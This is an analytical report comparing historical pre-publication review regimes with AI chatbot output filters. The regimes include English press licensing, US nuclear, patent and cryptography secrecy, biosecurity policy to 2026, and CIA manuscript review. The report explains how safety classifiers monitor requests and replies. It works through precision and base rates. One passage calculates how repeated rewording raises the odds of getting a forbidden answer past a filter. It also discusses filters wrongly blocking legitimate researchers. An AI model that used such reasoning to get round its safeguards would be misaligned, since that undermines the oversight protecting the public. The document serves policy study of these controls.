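# Lessons from topic-based review before publication for filtering high-risk AI outputs

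## Review before publication and its likeness to AI output filters

Prior review is a check that a text, an invention or an answer must pass before release. Governments have applied it to books, films, patents, encryption software and nuclear physics, usually with a topic gate, a rule that sends some subjects to stricter review than others. AI companies now run a similar check on what their chatbots write. A question about pathogens, nerve agents, nuclear weapons or cyberattack gets closer inspection than a request for a recipe, and the company may block the answer, pass the question to a less capable model or reserve the answer for users whose identity it has verified. The older regimes have a long record of mistakes and evasions. How much of that record applies to AI filters depends on how similarly the two kinds of check work.

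### Checking first or punishing later

The usual alternative to prior review is to let people publish and punish them afterward if publishing broke the law. The classic American account of the difference is *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), by the Yale law professor Thomas Emerson. It defines prior restraint as official limits on expression that apply before publication. The doctrine concerns the method of control rather than the content, so a state may be free to punish a newspaper for an obscene article but have no right to inspect the article before it is published.

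Under England's Licensing Act of 1662, nobody could print anything without entering it with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and obtaining a licence from the appropriate official of state or church. The Act also capped the number of master printers at twenty, made them register their presses and let officials search houses and shops for suspect printing. The House of Commons refused to renew the law in 1695. Emerson points out that the House mostly complained about fees, searches and restrictions on trade, and hardly addressed whether licensing was wrong in principle. Prosecutions for seditious libel continued and grew more frequent. When the jurist William Blackstone later defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", he meant only freedom from restraint before publication. The surrounding passage, which *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69)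 on Seditious Libel* reprints, lists fines and corporal punishment for libellers.

Emerson gives mostly administrative reasons why it matters so much whether the state acts before or after publication, even if the writer may end up in prison either way. A licenser inspects everything, including routine and innocent work, while a prosecutor looks at the few cases that draw a complaint. Prosecution also takes state time, money and staff, whereas a licenser can refuse "by a simple stroke of the pen". The author must then contest the refusal without a jury or a presumption of innocence, and usually out of public view. A work that finally gets its licence may be out of date by then. Emerson also thought the job corrupts judgment, since a censor's career depends on finding things to suppress. He had plenty of anecdotes to support this last claim, but he conceded that nobody had properly studied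 the psychology of censors.

Prior review also has some advantages over punishment after publication, some of which Emerson notes. Some publishers prefer a licence because it tells them whether they may publish before they risk a trial. Prior review is also easier to enforce, since a court need only ask whether the publisher had approval. A state that punishes ruthlessly after publication can silence more people than a mild licenser would.

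The best argument for reviewing dangerous technical material before publication appears in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, in which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed the rules of biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology to advise AI laboratories on what to publish. They note that nobody can take information back once it is out, whereas a laboratory that withholds a finding can still release it later. Punishing someone for publishing a weapon design does not remove the design from circulation. Withholding is not fully reversible either, because a finding released three years late may have lost most of its use, but the argument is still strong for the most dangerous material.

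Seven regimes supply most of the record:

- **Press licensing:** for most of the later seventeenth century, English printers needed official approval before they could print.
- **Nuclear secrecy:** US law treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it.
- **Patent secrecy:** the US government can order inventors to keep an invention secret and hold back the patent.
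- **Officials' writings:** former intelligence officers submit their manuscripts to their old agency before publication.
- **Cryptography:** US arms-export rules once required a licence for encryption software, which the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged in court as a restraint on speech.
- **Biosecurity:** funders, expert boards and journals examine some work on dangerous pathogens before it appears.
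- **Film classification:** boards view films before cinemas show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), as U.S. Reports summarises it, the Supreme Court accepted compulsory submission only if the censor carries the burden of proof and a court rules promptly.

### What an AI output filter does

An AI output filter is software that checks a chatbot's answer before or while the user receives it. It works alongside the model's own training to decline certain requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes filters on inputs, which look for dangerous requests, from filters on outputs, which look for dangerous content in the reply. Filters rely mainly on a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or answers into allowed and restricted. The classifier typically produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold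 above which the filter steps in.

Newer filters read the question and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which the classifier assesses the request and then keeps reassessing the reply as the model writes it, so an answer can be stopped partway through. One check uses little compute and covers all traffic, while another uses more and examines only exchanges that look suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also examines this arrangement for Google's models. In a trial on real traffic, the Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

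Output filtering is licensing in Emerson's terms, because the filter inspects every output, a single refusal does the company almost no harm, and the user has to act next after a refusal. But the two differ in four obvious ways.

Filtering a chatbot's answers differs from review before publication because the answers are private. Brown (2026) observes in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that a person facing a filtered chatbot may still ask it anything. The person loses the reply, not an audience, so the injury falls on a reader rather than on an author, as it did under licensing. Losing the reply can still be an injury. Brown discusses a right to seek and receive information, and cites a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court acknowledged that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist limited the rights of the Americans who wanted to hear him. A chatbot's answers are also less private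 than a letter, because it will give much the same answer to anyone who asks, making one unfiltered answer available to every user of the service.

A company's filter also differs from state review because free-speech rights traditionally protect people from governments. In the United States, a developer's decision about what its chatbot may say could itself count as protected expression. If a government ordered the filtering, the law on review before publication would become relevant again. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect US courts to tolerate a licensing scheme for the release of AI models. They expect much more trouble for a scheme that classified AI research as secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Calling a company's filter censorship also obscures a useful distinction. *Are LLMs Good Safety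 Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses "censorship" only for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, and treats other refusals as a wider class.

The difference in ownership also changes the incentives. Emerson's censor advanced professionally by suppressing material, whereas an AI company is under commercial pressure, at least in ordinary times, to block less. Blocking too much annoys paying customers, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the earlier system's refusal rate and computing cost limited its viability.

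A human reader might need weeks to review a manuscript, while a classifier can check an answer as the model writes it. This nearly eliminates the delay that worried Emerson when the material is harmless, but it also nearly eliminates deliberation. Two human readers may disagree about a borderline page, which gives an author some hope of a second opinion, whereas a single classifier tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar request.

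Finally, users can try again immediately, whereas an author in 1670 could not submit a hundred rewordings of a rejected pamphlet in a day. If each attempt at a forbidden answer independently had a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal, and this raises their chance of success. However, as Clifford notes, a company can watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, then warn, restrict or ban them. Retrying also helps honest users, who can often rephrase a question that the filter blocked by mistake.

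### Errors, and what rarity does to them

Any such check blocks some harmless material (false positives) and lets some harmful material through (false negatives). *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, uses the standard definitions of the two rates that measure these mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. A filter with 90% recall therefore misses one harmful request in ten.

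Neither rate tells a company how many of its blocks were right. For that it needs the base rate, the share of all requests that really are harmful. Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Of all requests, a share p·r is harmful and blocked, and a share f·(1−p) is harmless and blocked. The share of blocked requests that are truly harmful, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

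p·r / (p·r + f·(1−p))

In an invented example, a filter with 90% recall screens a million requests, 10 of them harmful. The last row of the table shows the same filter in a test where half of the million requests are harmful.

| Harmful requests in a million | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18% |
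| 10 | 0.05% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |

The first and last rows describe the same filter. It has high precision on the balanced test, but in use more than 99.8% of its blocks are mistakes. This is why *SITO* warns that precision on a balanced test set overstates precision in deployment. When harmful requests are this rare, perfect recall barely helps, since catching all 10 instead of 9 raises precision in the first row from 0.18% to 0.20%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten raises precision almost tenfold.

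This is also why Anthropic's drop from 0.38% to 0.05% matters. Those figures are the share of exchanges the system flagged, rightly or wrongly, but if nearly all traffic is harmless, they are close to the false-positive rates. Per million exchanges, flags fell from 3,800 to 500.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through this arithmetic for lie-detector tests on government staff. It used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence on polygraphs would justify. When the threshold was set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed. A threshold chosen to protect loyal employees reduced that number to 39, but 8 spies passed. If the same test were given to criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83% of those who failed would be guilty. Across the ranges the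 council examined, the base rate made more difference than either the test's accuracy or the threshold.

A topic gate is partly meant to raise the base rate of harmful requests among those checked. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the general point that confining checks to high-value decision points can improve precision. To extend the invented example, suppose that all 10 harmful requests are among 10,000 requests about biology, and the filter checks only those. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it now blocks 50 harmless requests and catches 9 harmful ones, which raises precision to about 15%.

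A filter's false-positive rate may vary with the kind of request, because harmless questions about a dangerous subject resemble harmful ones far more than requests for recipes do. When *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity on 70 legitimate requests matched in topic to harmful ones, even the reference settings blocked between 9 and 18 of them, or 13% to 26%. These requests were deliberately hard cases, so the results say little about ordinary traffic, but they suggest that a filter's mistakes will fall mainly on people who work in the field.

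### Weighing one error against the other

A filter with 0.18% precision can still be useful. In the invented example, it wrongly blocks about 556 requests for each harmful one it stops, or about 56 at the lower false-positive rate. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrongful block does and how much the harmful answer would have done. Frustrating 556 users is not justified to keep one person from getting help with a clumsy phishing email, but it may be justified to withhold an answer that would have removed a real obstacle to a biological weapon. Even then, the nine blocked requests are an upper limit on the benefit, because some of those users will reword the question and succeed, or find the answer elsewhere.

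The National Research Council explains that, for a test of given accuracy, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the choice rests on a value judgment about security threats missed and innocent people accused. The council wanted elected officials or their designees to make that judgment, but with AI filters, companies mostly make it themselves. The council also noted that false accusations do more damage when the accused are vital to national security. A vaccine researcher who loses a day because a filter blocked a question is a similar case.

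As a partial solution, doctors usually screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests only when they have a more accurate follow-up for people who test positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up, so the council advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. An AI company has more options, such as sending a flagged request to a better classifier or letting a weaker model answer it. These reduce the harm from each false positive even where the company cannot make false positives rarer.

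## How restricted topics and tiers are defined

Limiting review to certain topics raises the share of harmful material among the items checked only if those topics are well defined. England's press law divided subjects among licensers. US nuclear law restricts a whole field of information until officials release parts of it, while the ordinary US secrecy system grades information by the damage its release might do. For years, US biosecurity policy covered research that involved both an organism on a list of dangerous organisms and an experiment on a list of worrying ones. AI companies now write their own topic lists and face the same choices.

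### Subjects divided among licensers

Section 2 of the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* sorted English books by subject and sent each kind to different officials.

| Subject | Who could license it |
|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, the chief justices or the chief baron |
| History of the realm and affairs of state | A principal secretary of state |
| Heraldry, titles of honour and coats of arms | The Earl Marshal or, if there was none, the senior heralds |
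| Everything else, including divinity, medicine and philosophy | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |

Most of these officials could appoint someone else to do the reading. The heads of the two universities could also license books printed there, except those on common law or matters of state. The division by topic predated the Act. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) traces the Act partly to a 1637 decree by the Star Chamber, a royal court. The decree's text, in British History Online's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, has much the same catch-all category for divinity, medicine and philosophy, but also includes poetry.

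This design sent each book to someone who knew its subject. A judge could spot a misleading law book, and a herald could spot a false coat of arms. But the official who knew a subject best often had the most to lose from a critical book about it. For example, secretaries of state licensed books on affairs of state, and bishops licensed books on theology.

Section 2 assigned each book to a reader by subject but didn't say what the reader should forbid. The next section of the Act had licensers certify that a book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church of England, the state or good manners, which left a lot to their judgment. Section 2 also had no rule for a book on two subjects, such as a history of the courts. Its catch-all covered every remaining subject, so books on subjects that nobody had thought of in 1662 needed permission, as did harmless ones such as recipe books.

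### A whole subject closed by default

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 used a catch-all definition for a single field. It defined Restricted Data as all data concerning the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission had cleared for publication. The 1954 Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies, kept the three areas and added weapon design to the first. It also relaxed the test for release. The 1946 law allowed publication only if it would not harm the country's defence and security, whereas since 1954 officials have had to find only that it poses no "undue risk" to them.

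The definition covers "all data", whoever created it. An engineer at a private company who works out a new way to enrich uranium has therefore produced Restricted Data, even if no official knows about it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, though the Act does not use the phrase. The government relied on the doctrine in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It did so again in 2001, when the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's powers, classified parts of a laser enrichment process that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately.

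Nobody could apply a rule this broad without further instructions. If officials had released nothing, it would cover even the fact that reactors make heat by splitting uranium. The Energy Department therefore issues classification guides, which divide a programme into topics. Each topic briefly describes a kind of fact and states whether it is unclassified or secret at a given level. Reviewers mark a document by comparing it with the topics, so they do not have to judge how dangerous each sentence is. The topics can be very narrow. In 1979 the department declassified the bare fact that a hydrogen bomb uses a fission stage to set off a fusion stage, but weapon designs remained secret. Under a 1997 department regulation, officials should also presume that basic science, including mathematics, chemistry and biology, is unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified.

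This design works well for new discoveries inside its field, because the rule covers them even if nobody foresaw them. Its main fault is that it is too broad, which the guides only partly fix. Many guides are secret, so a private author cannot look up whether a paragraph is allowed. The design also does not cover hazards outside its three areas. Information about spreading radioactive material with ordinary explosives mostly falls outside them, and no comparable US law makes a new nerve agent or pathogen secret from the moment somebody describes it.

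### Levels set by expected damage

Most US government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, rather than the Atomic Energy Act. The order sets three levels. Information is Confidential if an official reasonably expects its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the official expects serious damage, and Top Secret if the official expects exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight broad categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction, and the government must own, produce or control it.

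Under the order, information stays unclassified until an official classifies it. Officials must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need, and they must choose the lower level when they are unsure between two. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security.

The levels let officials vary how strictly they protect information, which a simple yes or no does not. Higher levels require stricter background checks, fewer readers and safer storage. The levels also apply to nuclear secrets, so a document can be marked Secret Restricted Data, where "Restricted Data" is the legal category and "Secret" is how tightly to guard it. The order also lets officials classify a collection of individually harmless facts if they reveal something together that they do not reveal separately. A reviewer who checks facts one at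 a time against a list would miss what the collection reveals.

Damage-based levels are vague. The order has no scale for "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage, so two sensible officials can put the same report at different levels. Officials must also predict the effect of a disclosure that may never happen, and if the document stays secret, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The order covers only information under government control, so it does not apply to a dangerous discovery in a private laboratory, even if an official could describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

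### Organisms crossed with experiments

Biology was harder to restrict by topic, since nearly all dangerous work resembles work that medicine needs. In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. The committee defined them by outcome and left the list of organisms open. They were experiments that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help somebody turn it into a weapon.

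The government's 2012 policy on "dual-use research of concern" added the organisms. It appeared during a dispute over laboratory-made H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported further rules for certain pathogens and toxins the following February. Under the 2012 policy, a project needed extra review only if it used one of 15 listed agents or toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, and was likely to produce one of seven listed effects. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious and widespread harm. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for much of the screening.

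Requiring a match on both lists made the rule easy to apply, because a laboratory that handled none of the 15 agents didn't need to check further. It also left a gap, since the 15 did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government partly filled this gap by pausing funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and by setting up a health-department panel in 2017 to review work that might produce a pandemic pathogen. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that critics complain that funding for work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan continued during the pause, and that the panel never saw those experiments. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in total. If the critics are right, the problem lay more with who decided whether a project was covered than with the list itself.

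The 2024 policy covered many more organisms, raised the number of listed effects for ordinary dual-use research to nine, and created a stricter tier for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the policy was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus.

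Hardly anyone got to use the policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, planned to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a policy that the government introduced "and then quickly rescinded".

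In the meantime, the order stopped federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to its researchers, reproduces NIH's short definition, which is based on whether research makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would suspend projects that met the definition, terminate some of those abroad, and consider no requests for exceptions. Experts had already objected that the order's wording was vague and broad enough to curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

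Their worry looks reasonable given what happened next. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, which may be why so many of the paused projects were in their field.

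### The 2026 policy

The replacement took more than fourteen months instead of 120 days. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, dropped the list of organisms. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The government has returned here to something like the Fink committee's approach, though it imposes a ban where the committee proposed review.

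The seven outcomes in the new policy closely follow the 2012 list. They include making an agent more harmful, undermining immunity or a vaccine, conferring resistance to treatment, and changing which hosts an agent infects. But the 2012 rule required both a listed agent and a listed effect, so dropping the agent list can only widen the range of work covered. The new definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so common bread mould seems to qualify. The 2012 list also made an exception for work that undermined a vaccine if there was a good clinical or agricultural reason. The new list omits this exception. Under a footnote, officials are instead to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against its possible harm.

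What keeps bread mould out in practice is a further condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An example is an outbreak that fills hospitals until they no longer function properly. Projects that meet this condition then fall into one of two tiers according to how likely a listed outcome is:

- **Prohibited:** the research seeks a listed outcome, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Federal agencies may not fund it.
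- **Potential:** the research could potentially produce a listed outcome, meaning that experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Agencies may fund it only after a single independent board has reviewed it.

Work falls outside both tiers if a listed outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. No numerical threshold separates "substantial" from "non-trivial". The researcher makes the initial assessment and must attest to it in writing. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work that arises unexpectedly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That penalty will probably lead cautious researchers to report too much.

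The health department promises "a single, clear standard" in its summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch preferred the 2024 version, and in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says the new policy could be interpreted in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement in which the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down such research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. The policy's text supports Lipsitch's reading more than the department's, because the single standard, though simpler than several overlapping ones, depends on undefined degrees of risk.

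The broad definition also has gaps. The policy governs federal money, so it only strongly encourages similar procedures for privately funded work at institutions that take no federal funds. It addresses publication mainly through advice to journals, whose editors "could consider" closer review of risky manuscripts. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents with software, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

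By late 2026 the new definitions existed, but much of what was needed to apply them was still missing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, said that projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the agency wrote its own rules. It allowed 90 days for setting up the board and 120 for agencies' guidance, so the guidance was due in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for it.

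### Screening 52,000 preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much published biology such lists would catch. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post manuscripts before peer review. They searched for names of agents, techniques and policy terms from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The search kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

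The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, and five, which the researchers devised, covered hazardous technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in different orders. They flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. This flagged 232 papers, only 13 of them in all three groups of criteria.

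The 52,000 figure in the study's abstract therefore refers to the keyword search, not the model's assessments. If the 23% rate held for all 2,361 papers, about 550 would be flagged, roughly 1% of the whole collection. This estimate is rough because the newest papers are not a random sample.

The researchers did no large-scale check against human experts, so the screen's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is also unknown. A worked example in their instructions to the model suggests that the screen flags papers broadly. The example scores a paper comparing how well naturally occurring H5N1 strains spread among hamsters. It awards 3 points for "enhancement", enough for a flag, even though the researchers' definition of that criterion requires deliberate enhancement and the paper's title describes only a comparison.

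The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected papers an average of 1.16 across all criteria, whereas gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave them 0.19. The researchers measured each model's self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.67 is enough for tentative findings and 0.80 for reliable ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. The paper also labels its fourth criterion inconsistently, as altered host range in the definitions but enhanced transmissibility in the table of agreement scores.

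As a check, the researchers also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected. These averaged only 0.02, so the model was not giving high scores to every biology paper. But 500 papers are too few to show that the search missed nothing important. If one rejected paper in 1,000 were hazardous, there would be about 50 hazardous papers among the 50,352 rejected, yet a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 61% of the time (0.999^500).

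Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not read the methods sections, supplements or code, which usually hold the details that matter most for misuse. They did not measure whether anyone could use the information, or how far a lack of laboratory skill would stop them. A keyword search finds only hazards that somebody has already named, and they point out that lists of agents fit poorly with new protein designs and synthetic sequences produced by AI.

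### One vaccine paper under each rule

In a hypothetical paper on a new vaccine, a laboratory grows a disease-causing bacterium, kills it, injects mice with the remains and reports whether they are protected. In a second version, the team also breeds a strain that the vaccine cannot stop, to learn how soon the vaccine might fail. The bacterium could be the one that causes plague, which was on the 2012 list, or the one that causes tuberculosis, which was not.

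| Rule | Grow it, kill it, test the vaccine | Also breed a vaccine-resistant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| An imaginary version of that Act for pathogens | Closed until officials release it | Closed until officials release it |
| Damage-based levels | Open, unless the government controls the work and can describe the damage | The same test, but the damage is easier to describe |
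| 2012 biosecurity policy | No extra review | Extra review for plague, none for tuberculosis |
| 2026 biosecurity policy | The researcher attests; the board reviews it only if a listed outcome is likely enough | No federal funding if it could cause significant harm to society |

The imaginary Act applies equally to both versions because it depends only on the subject. An official would have to release ordinary vaccine research topic by topic, much as the Energy Department has done with reactor physics. Damage-based levels do not apply to either version of a university's paper unless the government controls the work. A military laboratory's paper might be classified Secret, but probably for revealing that soldiers lacked protection against some strain rather than for explaining how to grow bacteria.

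The 2012 policy sensibly separates the two versions for plague but leaves out the second one for tuberculosis. The 2026 policy includes it, but makes the status of ordinary vaccine papers less certain. This is because bacteria can change over many generations in a laboratory, and the researcher has to judge whether experts would consider a listed outcome non-trivially likely. For most vaccine work, the answer should be no.

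The bioRxiv screen could flag even an ordinary paper. One of its criteria covers detailed methods for growing or purifying dangerous pathogens, although growing a pathogen is not among the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself on that criterion at a level of only 0.54, so a borderline abstract could fall above the threshold in one run and below it in another.

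## How human reviewers decide, and what recourse authors have

When a paper's topic triggers a review, someone has to read the paper and decide, and the author needs a way to object if the decision is wrong. US practice has varied widely on both points. In the early 1980s, cryptographers could show their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and then ignore its advice. Former intelligence officers must get permission to publish, sometimes from several agencies. An advisory board with no power to block publication persuaded journals to delay two papers on H5N1 bird flu, then changed its mind.

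### Cryptography, from threats to a voluntary scheme

In 1977 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, was preparing a symposium that included several papers on powerful new encryption methods. It received a letter warning that presenting them might expose the authors and the society to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, describes the episode. The letter's author, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead and the government took no action, though faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to make sure of their universities' legal backing. Admiral Inman, then NSA director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that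 Meyer had written on his own initiative.

The government used its legal powers against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent on his encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date, and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October. Publicity got Davida's order withdrawn in about two months, but it would not have helped an inventor whose case got no press coverage.

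The NSA also tried to influence which research received public money. The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to send it cryptography proposals for comment, but would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, because it thought openly publishing the results would seriously harm national security. NSF funded both proposals. Adleman's grant required him to show NSF any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while they were reviewed. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT considered the condition unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

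The NSA had reason to worry that foreign governments could learn from published research how to make codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. American equipment was also slow to change. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. But Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could damage security, because businesses needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage.

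In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered making all authors submit their cryptography papers. It rejected this partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was necessary, having never sought security clearances for its members. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. It recommended a trial with these rules:

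1. The NSA decides which research areas to cover, after consulting the relevant technical societies.
2. It invites authors to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It promptly returns each manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it proposes, and explains them as far as feasible.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
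5. Authors and publishers remain free not to take part, and free to reject any restriction.

The NSA's appointees were a minority on the committee that heard authors' cases, though the executive branch appointed all five members. Authors' main protection was that they could publish regardless of the committee's decision.

Davida was the only member of the group to reject the proposal, and he argued against any restraints in a minority report. He thought it was difficult to separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue that controls were necessary. Congress never made the scheme compulsory. His point about basic research has held up better, because anyone who reviews technical work has to make the same distinction.

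By 1982 the scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA judged that two (about 4%) had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But authors who distrusted the NSA could choose not to submit papers, so the figures do not show how many sensitive papers appeared without review. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. It also saw a danger in reviewing a paper for security while the journal was reviewing it for publication.

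Wallerstein gave three reasons to doubt that the scheme would work in other fields, without trying to settle the question. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it was competent to judge the papers. And papers that would interfere with its work were rare. By contrast, biologists post tens of thousands of preprints a year on bioRxiv alone, and no single agency has the role in biology that the NSA had in cryptography.

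### Former officials' manuscripts

CIA officers sign a secrecy agreement when they join, and it binds them for life, so they must submit their writing for review even after they leave. The agency's rules for authors, set out in CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, require them to submit anything related to intelligence before they show it to an editor, a co-author or even a relative. The rules cover novels, speeches, résumés and tattoos, but not writing about gardening or wine. Officers must also submit work on subjects outside their own job if they had access to classified information on those subjects.

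Other agencies have their own rules, some broader. For years the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, required former staff to submit any publication that discussed national security. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, cites an estimate that more than 1.5% of the US population is subject to some kind of review requirement.

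At the CIA, the board's staff pass a manuscript to officers from the parts of the agency whose secrets it might contain. The CIA's *Prepublication Review Procedures* (2013) also involve the author's supervisor and include a check for "appropriateness" as well as for classified information. If the text might reveal another agency's secrets, the CIA also sends it to that agency. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Prepublication review can't improve while overclassification surges* puts the CIA's review volume at 184,000 pages a year as of 2015, or more than 700 pages every working day.

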